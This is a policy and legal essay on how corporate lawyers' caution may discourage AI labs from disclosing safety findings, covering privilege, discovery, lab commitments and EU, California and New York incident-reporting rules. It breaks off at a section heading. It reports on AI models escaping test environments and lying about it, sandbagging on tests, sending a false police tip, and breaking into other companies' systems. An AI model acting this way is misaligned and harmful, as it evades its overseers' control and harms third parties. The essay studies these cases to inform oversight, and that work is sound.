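# Legal caution in AI labs and the disclosure of safety findings to governments

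## Why company lawyers limit disclosure, and what AI labs have promised

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, test those systems for dangerous behavior, and many have publicly promised to share safety information with governments. But corporate lawyers have long advised their clients to keep damaging material off the record and to give officials no more than the law requires. Governments depend on the labs for much of what they know about unreleased models, so if labs follow this advice instead of keeping their promises, officials may learn of a danger only after it has hurt someone.

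Suppose a lab is testing an unreleased model, and the model gets out of the restricted computer environment meant to contain it, then gives a false account of what it did. Engineers stop the run. The model has hurt no one, no customer data has leaked, and the engineers expect to fix the fault within weeks. The lab now has a safety finding, meaning anything a lab learns from tests, research or incidents that bears on whether its AI system could cause serious harm. Someone at the company has to decide whether to tell a government.

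US law mostly lets AI companies decide whether to disclose safety findings. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal rule that requires a developer to disclose alarming AI behavior before it causes concrete harm, though state laws and data-breach rules cover particular cases. Managers therefore make the decision, and they will ask the company's lawyers.

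### What in-house counsel are for

In-house counsel are lawyers employed by the company. They draft contracts, check that the business complies with the law, manage the company's side of lawsuits and investigations, and warn managers about legal risk. Their client is the company, not the public or the researcher who ran a safety test.

US states write this into their rules of professional conduct. Under the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, a typical version, a company's lawyer represents the organization as it acts through its officers, directors and employees. The lawyer ordinarily has to accept their decisions even if they look unwise, and the official comment extends this to decisions "entailing serious risk". A lawyer who thinks the government ought to hear about the escaped model can tell the managers so and press the point with the board, but cannot simply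 call an official.

The exceptions are narrow. If someone at the company is breaking the law in a way that is likely to injure the company badly, the lawyer must report it up the chain. If the board then insists on a clear violation, the lawyer may disclose the matter outside the company. But the American Bar Association's model wording, which appears in the IADC's *Materials for PLR Presentation*, a set of papers from an association of defense lawyers, allows this only as far as the lawyer thinks necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organization. Harm to outsiders alone does not permit disclosure under this rule. A separate confidentiality rule lets lawyers in most states disclose information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious bodily harm, a standard that a contained test failure would rarely meet. In the ordinary case, silence probably breaks no law, so the lawyer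 has nothing to report up the chain.

### Four legal terms

Much of a company lawyer's caution comes from discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents. In a 2018 article for Above the Law, a hospital's in-house lawyer recalled confronting a colleague over a careless email and realizing that nobody had ever told the staff that opposing counsel could obtain such records.

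Opponents in a lawsuit hope to find proof of notice, meaning that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger before harm occurred. FindLaw's *Safe Communication* gives the example of an engineer who spots a possible design flaw and emails a supervisor about it, meaning to help. If someone later sues, the email may show that the company knew.

Privilege protects certain communications with lawyers, and material prepared for litigation, from disclosure to the opposing side. According to ACC Docket's *Did We Say That?*, a training article from an association of corporate lawyers, copying a lawyer on an email does not make it privileged, and ordinary business communications with in-house counsel are not privileged either.

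Waiver is the loss of privilege, usually because someone has shown the material to an outsider. A company that waives privilege for one document may lose it for others, as Bloomberg Law's *Practical Tips For ‘Anticipation of Litigation’ Discovery* warns. A government can count as an outsider. Farella Braun + Martel's *Battling Government Investigations Series* says that companies cooperating with investigators always run some risk of waiver, because it is very hard to share the facts of an internal inquiry without revealing what people told the lawyers who ran it.

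### Write carefully, admit nothing, answer what they ask

Those four terms lead to the usual advice of minimal disclosure, which means recording, admitting and sharing no more than the law requires. ACC Docket illustrates it with a training program at a fictional manufacturer whose research staff have been arguing by email about a device that may kill patients. The program teaches them to assume that their writing will last forever, to copy as few people as possible, and never to "draw conclusions about the cause of a reported problem or injury". That last instruction conflicts with the job of an AI safety team, which is to work out why a model misbehaved and write it down.

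FindLaw goes further and suggests phone calls or meetings instead of email when an employee has a concern about a product. At the extreme, a company tries to leave no record at all. During a US government antitrust case, Google kept deleting employee chats after 24 hours even though it knew it was under investigation. Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject To Lit Hold* (2024) reported that Judge Amit Mehta was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid a paper trail "for regulators and litigants", but declined to punish it.

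Good defense lawyers also see risks in writing too little. Maskin (2012), in *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance*, argues against a "document freeze" because missing records look like guilt to a jury, and because a company that stops writing also loses the documents that would have shown it taking care. Maskin wants a supervisor who receives a worrying memo to "close the loop" with a second one showing how the company considered and dealt with the problem. By this reasoning, a lab is better off with a full record of the escaped model and the repair than with no record. But Maskin also advises employees, in a checklist, to phone when a subject is sensitive and a document is unnecessary. An anxious engineer will probably remember that advice most easily.

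Lawyers are similarly cautious with officials. In regulatory defense, they try to limit enforcement by answering questions narrowly, disputing definitions and admitting nothing. A mild form appears in UCLA's *The FDA or OHRP Inspection*, which prepares university staff for federal inspections of clinical research. It tells staff to answer honestly and completely but to answer only the question asked, and it lists "DO NOT volunteer information" alongside "DO NOT lie". *Responding to Requests From Authorities*, a handbook by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes two goals: to give the authority what it needs while keeping its trust, and to "appropriately cabin the scope of inquiry". It also warns that looking evasive will hurt a company.

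None of this is dishonest, but it all applies only when an official asks questions. In the ordinary case, no official knows that the test took place, so a company that fully answers every question will still tell the government nothing about it.

### What the labs have promised

A transparency commitment is a lab's voluntary public promise to share safety information. In theory, such promises should fill the gap, because they commit a lab to share this information without being asked.

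The first major set of promises appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to it in July 2023, and nine more followed over the next year. They promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The details are looser. Companies will establish or join a forum that "can facilitate" the sharing of information on emerging risks, and they will engage closely with governments "as appropriate". The text sets no deadline and names no office that should receive a report. A separate promise to publish safety evaluations applies to significant public releases, so it would not cover a model still in testing.

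Sixteen companies agreed to the second set at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its seventh paragraph asks each company to be publicly transparent about how it carries out its safety framework, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Companies should still share details they can't publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", though the text again adds "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so an American lab would be expected to share these details with the US government, not the British one.

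The Seoul wording comes closer to the plain case than the White House wording. It allows for a confidential channel to a government for material that a lab will not publish. But the information to be shared is about how the lab implements its framework, including its risk assessments, the danger thresholds it has set, and what it does when a model crosses one. That may or may not cover a single bad test result. A careful lawyer could read both texts and correctly tell the managers that neither obliges them to report the escaped model.

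The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Donald Trump published it on September 29, 2026. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Labs have kept such promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on their 2023 White House commitments, using public evidence, and found an average of 53 percent.

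### Who hears the finding

The legal risk of disclosure depends on the audience. If the lab publishes the test result, anyone can read it, including lawyers for future plaintiffs, who would otherwise have to sue and reach discovery to see it. Publication also invites scrutiny of the lab's earlier statements about safety. Merken and Scarcella point out that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company for concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about its safeguards. That threat can lead a lab to be candid, but it can just as easily lead it to say less about safety in the first place.

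When a company shares safety findings with another lab, its lawyers worry about trade secrets, antitrust law and discovery. Exchanges of information between competitors can draw antitrust scrutiny, and the other lab's files are as open to discovery in a lawsuit as the company's own. Unlike a government, however, the other lab cannot fine or prosecute the company.

A government can act on what a company tells it. A report may go to technical staff at a testing institute who have no power to punish, but they may work beside or talk to officials who do. Cleary Gottlieb observes that a request for voluntary disclosure sometimes becomes compulsory if it isn't satisfied. Before agreeing to send a report, a lawyer will therefore ask who else in government could see it and under what confidentiality rules.

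### The claim in five premises

People who worry about all this are describing a chilling effect, the discouragement of useful conduct, here reporting, by fear of legal consequences. Their claim, with the remedy they usually propose, rests on five premises:

1. Opponents can use a recorded safety finding against the company.
2. Sharing the finding with a government adds to the company's exposure.
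3. Lawyers therefore advise companies to record and share less.
4. Labs follow that advice where disclosure is optional.
5. Legal protection for reports would bring out more of them.

Court records bear most directly on premise 1, and there are plenty from other industries. Maskin cites a 1991 Florida case in which plaintiffs won a $7.54 million jury award using documents that showed Sears engineers had recommended changes to the design of a baby exerciser. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI companies to face countless court fights "with a historic paper trail to tap". It is harder to establish whether a lab that records a finding and fixes the fault ends up worse off than a lab that wrote nothing.

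Assessing premise 2 requires comparing the lab's legal exposure if it shares the test log with its exposure if it doesn't. The log is already in the lab's files, where a plaintiff might obtain it through discovery whether or not the government has a copy. Sharing it adds exposure only if the lab loses some legal protection by doing so, or if sharing alerts opponents who would not have known to look or informs an agency that can penalize the lab. Rulings on waiver and cases in which a voluntary report led to enforcement would help settle whether it does.

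Evidence on premise 3 is lopsided because privilege hides most legal advice. Outsiders see generic training materials and the private messages that occasional disputes force into the open. In October 2025, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court examined four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed their lawyers' advice. In two, researchers passed on counsel's advice to remove parts of a study on teenage users' vulnerability because government enforcers could use it. Another concerned counsel's efforts to block or redesign research because of lawsuits. Williams found probable cause to think that Meta had sought the advice to obscure its liability. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quoted a spokesperson who called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions". The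 messages are researchers' accounts of what lawyers told them, and Meta was already facing lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to what counsel tells a lab that has not yet been sued.

Premise 4 is about how labs behave, and outsiders can't count findings that a lab never reports. The best evidence comes from incidents that became known some other way, because outsiders can then check what the lab had told officials, and when. Even when a lab is shown to have stayed silent, its managers may have done so without consulting a lawyer, because they feared embarrassment, wanted to protect trade secrets, or doubted that the result was real.

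Premise 5 is about a remedy, usually a safe harbor, which is a rule that protects a company from stated legal consequences if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. Medicine and cybersecurity have tried versions of this. The useful evidence is how the number and quality of reports changed after the protection took effect, preferably where little else changed. The premise could fail even if the other four hold, since a lab with strong commercial reasons for silence might not report even with legal protection.

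## What AI labs must report and what they may keep to themselves

Legal caution has the most influence where disclosure is optional, since advising silence where the law requires a report would mean advising the client to break the law. As of December 2026, the law doesn't require labs to disclose most safety findings. The European Union and California have binding rules in force for the largest AI developers, and New York's take effect on January 1, 2027. Nearly all of the reporting requirements in these rules depend on serious harm or a security breach.

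### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. Companies must report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and, where relevant, to national authorities. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

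The reporting duty covers only serious incidents. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and does not require providers to report incidents that aren't serious. That guidance covers a separate duty, under Article 73, on providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that providers of general-purpose models can use it as a reference point.

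Independent experts wrote a code of practice that sets out the details for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. ITPro reported that Google and OpenAI had agreed to sign and that Meta had refused, citing "legal uncertainties". The duty in Article 55 still applies to Meta, but the company has not accepted the code's timetable.

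The site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the code's safety chapter in full. It sets four deadlines for an initial report, depending on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
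| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Press accounts often give only part of this timetable. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, for example, mentions only the five-day and fifteen-day deadlines. The similar deadlines under Article 73 add to the confusion. Freshfields, another law firm, lists them as 15, 10 and 2 days, with no five-day limit for security breaches.

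Under the code, a company must report the harm if it reasonably suspects that its model caused it. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, while the root-cause analysis can come later. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final version within 60 days of the resolution.

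The code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss alone does not trigger an incident report. Companies include near misses only as supporting data when they may be connected to a serious incident. Companies also have some discretion over what counts as serious. Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves open.

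### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An event qualifies if it is one of these:

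- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

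"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evasion of the developer's control. Only the deception clause can require a report when nobody has been harmed.

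The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company with a frontier model must file the same reports but doesn't face this penalty. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports required by the legislature, lists the first annual account as due on January 1, 2027.

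New York began with a much broader rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first signed, used the term "safety incident", which JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes as an event that provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq gives the example of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The escaped model described earlier would probably have qualified, even if it had injured no one.

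Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement for that wording on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert, describes the new version as closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the new text, repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. New York kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than California's, and has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements, so it could use regulation to restore some of what the replacement removed.

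All of these deadlines depend on when the company learns of an incident, not when it happens. The EU's starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's when the company discovers the incident. New York's starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Even if the tip had counted as a reportable incident, most of that delay would have passed before any reporting period began. New York's wording at least leaves less room for a company that has the facts to put off deciding whether they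 amount to an incident.

### Federal rules and bills

The US has no general federal reporting duty, but some ordinary business rules apply to AI companies. Merken and Scarcella cite a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so the rule would apply to it once listed. All 50 states also require companies to notify people of breaches that expose certain personal data.

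In October 2026 the executive branch began asking AI labs to disclose more. Anthropic had told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Congress had passed no law requiring such reports.

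A day later, Hoefer reports, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They focus on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the measures its operator uses to limit or oversee it. An event can count without harming outsiders, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were its primary cause. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, which do not trigger reporting under the EU code or either state law. The federal definition would therefore cover far more safety findings than any binding rule does, but companies can ignore it without penalty.

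Federal guidance could still become legally binding through state law. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standards are at least equivalent. A developer that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standards would violate California law. New York's law has a similar provision.

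Congress is considering several proposals. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported that a House bill was introduced on June 25, 2026. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), from a Ukrainian news site, describes the AI Incident Reporting Act. Developers of covered models would have seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most dangerous cases to Congress. Reportable incidents include attempts to evade control, unauthorized access, resistance to shutdown, and potentially dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity or critical infrastructure. Fines could reach $2 million.

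*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would impose incident reporting and outside audits on advanced AI developers. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators were also debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This would let officials request information but would not require companies to volunteer it. Because California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it, a weak federal statute could reduce what companies must report.

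### Four hard cases

These rules are fairly clear in some cases and leave others to the company's judgment. From January, New York's rules will lead to the same answers as California's.

| Safety finding | EU | California | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability found in testing | No incident report | No incident report, but a periodic summary may be due | No |
| Deception with no outside effect | No | Possibly | No |
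| Agents posting on a stranger's website | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Break-in at another company | Yes, if serious | Usually not | Only if investors or personal data are affected |

Suppose tests show that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, but nobody has used it to do so. There is then no serious incident under EU law and no critical safety incident under California law. Officials may still learn of the result, but more slowly. Companies that signed the EU code give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards when they bring it to market, and they must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results, to hand over on request. In California, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. If it uses the model internally, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of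 the resulting catastrophic risk, usually within three months. A lab that shelved the model would have no such deadline. Companies also choose how much detail to include in a summary.

Deception inside the lab is harder to classify. In the earlier example, an unreleased model escapes its restricted environment and gives a false account of what it did. Whether California requires a report depends first on the purpose of the test. The event falls outside the deception clause if engineers were testing whether the model would escape and lie about it, but it may fall inside if they were testing its coding ability. The company must then decide whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Engineers who stopped the run at once and expect to fix the fault could reasonably say no, and a cautious lawyer could reasonably agree. In that case, the reporting rules don't require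 the company to share its reasoning with the state.

EU rules don't cover this case. The code treats deceptive abilities as a source of risk for companies to assess, and its glossary defines deception and gives the example of a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. An episode without serious harm or a serious breach is at most a near miss under the code. Under the voluntary federal practices, the escape would very likely be a control incident.

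OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what a system's developers intended. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which sets reporting deadlines, but agreed that the wiki posts fit none of the code's categories cleanly. It would be hard to call clutter on an abandoned site serious harm to property. The posts don't clearly meet California's criteria either, since nobody was injured and posting on a third party's site is not in itself deception of the developer. The visa applications are similarly hard to classify, though Hoefer thinks they look much like the control incidents in the federal practices. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to publish its own disclosure framework within weeks, which would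 leave the company setting the standard for its own reports.

Europe has the clearest rule on reporting an AI's break-in at another company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, and Anthropic later reported that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that expressly includes cyberattacks. People could still disagree about whether a particular intrusion was serious.

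California's reporting rules for intrusions are weak. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other damage from a break-in must be reported only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, so an ordinary intrusion would have to fit the deception clause. The statute's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that includes access to weights that damages property, but that definition does not govern what companies must report. Federal securities rules may require a notice if the intrusion is material to a listed company's investors, and state breach laws may require one if it exposes personal data. In many cases the victim will have to give that notice, and it will contain little about why the AI system attacked.

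### How far the voluntary promises go

Where no rule compels a report, governments depend on the labs' transparency commitments. Two studies from 2025 examined how much those commitments amount to.

Wang and colleagues reached the 53 percent average mentioned earlier by testing companies' conduct against 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the eight White House commitments. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

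Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly. The point therefore reflects government testers' access and is not evidence that either company told officials about a problem it had found itself. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to pass non-public information to the government.

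Under the study's method, a company that privately briefed officials would score zero unless it published evidence of the briefing, which the White House commitments did not require. The 12.5 percent score for sharing with government is therefore best read as a measure of publicly visible arrangements. The number of such arrangements has grown since the study's cutoff. California now receives reports by law, the federal agencies have opened channels for incidents and near misses, and Anthropic has told the government about its own models' unintended actions. These reports show that some sharing happens, but nobody can calculate what proportion of their findings companies disclose without knowing what they withheld.

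The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), assessed the documents that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit to explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so stronger promises were evidently possible.

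The commitments are weak largely because of their wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development. Google DeepMind wrote of "aiming" to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model both reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a "material risk to overall public safety". OpenAI promised to publish some of the information behind its release decisions for "major deployments", but did not commit to alerting outsiders if a model reached its highest capability threshold. Anthropic made a firmer commitment to notify a relevant authority if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 standard, its baseline safeguards. That promise concerned a model's capability level, so it would not necessarily cover the escape of a weaker model.

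None of the twelve labs promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A lab could therefore hire testers and still control whether the public, and perhaps the government, saw the results.

The study doesn't establish who chose this wording or why, so lawyers may not be responsible for it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. An engineer who doesn't know what next year's model will do has good reason to avoid a rigid rule. They also graded documents without checking practice, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

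Since then, the law has given companies a stronger reason to keep their commitments vague. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and New York will have a similar rule from January. A company that promises to notify officials within ten days of a dangerous test result violates its framework if it misses that deadline. If it says only that it aims to share such results where appropriate, a violation is much harder to prove. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which discourages companies from overstating their safety but doesn't encourage them to make specific promises.

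Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in developers' frameworks had weakened over time, and that without change logs or explanations, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. SB 53 addresses this problem too, by requiring large developers in California to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, along with a justification.

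## How a recorded safety finding becomes evidence in court

Where no law requires a lab to report a safety finding, the lab can keep it private, but people who later sue may still be able to obtain it. Premise 1 of the chilling-effect claim is that opponents can use a recorded finding against the company. US courts clearly allow this, and a written warning makes several kinds of legal claim easier to win. How much easier depends on the kind of claim and on who read the warning.

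### One memo in a lawsuit

Suppose the engineer who stopped the run described earlier, in which a model escaped its restricted environment and gave a false account of what it did, sends a supervisor a one-page memo. It describes the escape, warns that the same thing could happen outside the lab, and asks for four weeks of work on the fault before release. Managers allow one week. Eight months later, an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's scheduling system, a patient misses an urgent operation and dies, and the family sues the lab.

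The lab has to preserve the memo once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. Opponents often send a letter to remove any doubt about when that duty began. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, state attorneys general asked the company in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) to preserve "all materials relating in any way to" the intrusion. If, after the duty begins, a company deletes electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable. Routine deletion before then is usually lawful.

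In discovery, the family's lawyers will ask for every record of the model leaving a test environment, which includes the memo. The lab can object if the burden of a search is out of proportion to the case, but a one-page memo is easy to find. A judge may order the lawyers to keep the memo confidential, but they can still use it and question the engineer under oath.

Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. That rule rarely keeps out a memo like this one. An employee's statement about matters within their job counts as the company's own when an opponent offers it against the company. If the lawyers use the memo only to prove that the supervisor received a warning, they don't need to show that the warning was correct. The lab can ask the judge to exclude the memo as unfairly prejudicial, and it can call other engineers who disagreed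 with the memo, but it will have a hard time persuading jurors that nobody had thought of the risk.

### What the memo adds to each claim

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone. A company can be negligent about a risk it should have known about, so the family could win without the memo. But expert witnesses usually disagree about what a sensible lab would have foreseen, and the memo largely settles that dispute.

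The memo also bears on what the lab should have done. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. The family can cite the memo as evidence that B was three more weeks of work and that an insider thought P was worth worrying about.

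The memo does much less to prove causation. The lab can reply that the week of work fixed the fault described in the memo and that the hospital break-in had another cause. Some people may also have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* urges courts to extend the duty of care to economic or emotional injuries that a model causes by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The proposal implies that the law does not already reliably cover those injuries. If the agent had only cost strangers money, the lab might have had a good defense whatever its engineer wrote.

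In a failure-to-warn claim, the family argues that the lab left a risk out of its warnings and instructions. In most states, they must show that the lab knew or should have known of the risk, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. The memo's date is strong evidence on the first point. This type of claim developed for physical products, and courts are still deciding whether it covers AI systems. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

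State attorneys general mostly rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid deceptive business practices. They generally don't have to prove injury or intent to deceive. If the lab's website promised that it tests models in secure environments, the memo is evidence that the promise was false, even if the model never hurt anyone. The company's knowledge does matter when a court sets the penalty. Arizona and Florida allow up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was of a kind the law forbids. A company with millions of users may have committed many violations.

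The memo can matter most for punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish. Ordinary carelessness doesn't justify them. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company generally has to pay punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified the wrongdoing.

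So it matters who received the memo. If it stopped with a junior supervisor, the family will struggle to get punitive damages. If the supervisor forwarded it to the vice president who cut four weeks to one, the family has evidence of a conscious choice. This is one reason defense lawyers advise staff to copy as few people as possible, which also keeps warnings from managers who could act on them. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages.

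### The 6D effect

*The 6D effect*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper on the forum LessWrong, describes how these rules affect companies. The name stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Before anyone writes a warning down, managers can hope to tell a court that they didn't know about the danger. Once an employee has sent even one email about it, they lose that defence, so ignoring the danger becomes legally riskier and they have a reason to look into it. The law already expects companies to deal with dangers that they should have known about, so the email doesn't create the duty, but it makes a breach much easier to prove.

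Managers and their lawyers can foresee that a written warning would force them to choose between paying for a fix and risking a larger award, so they may prefer that nobody write one. The rule that makes companies more careful after a warning therefore also gives them a reason to discourage warnings. Casper wants employees of risky companies to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and wants AI labs to adopt explicit policies of documenting every discussion of risk.

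The post's three examples do not support the theory equally well. The strongest is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. Jurors heard that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable, and awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The 2023 settlement of English claims over London's Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, is weaker evidence. Those claims never reached a judgment, and residents had published fire-safety warnings on a blog, so no one needed discovery to read them.

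In November 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of *Hardwick v. 3M*, a case about persistent industrial chemicals, because the plaintiff couldn't show whose chemicals were in his blood. Proof that the makers knew of the risks could not make up for that. Casper wrongly describes a ruling against the company because it had known of the risks, but the trial court had only let the case proceed as a class action.

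In the comments on *The 6D effect*, a railway engineer recalled an email pointing out that train drivers could sound their horns more quietly than regulations allow. As a result, the engineer said, every new train got a louder horn, which annoyed the neighbors and saved no lives. A company that fears a document may act on it, but may choose an action because it will look good in court.

Another commenter doubted that avoiding records protects a company much, because the engineer can testify to having told the chief executive. If the company cites the lack of a record to deny this, the other side can show jurors the policy that discouraged records. These are anonymous opinions, but the point is sound so long as the engineer remembers the conversation and is willing to testify, neither of which a memo requires.

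### The state suits against OpenAI

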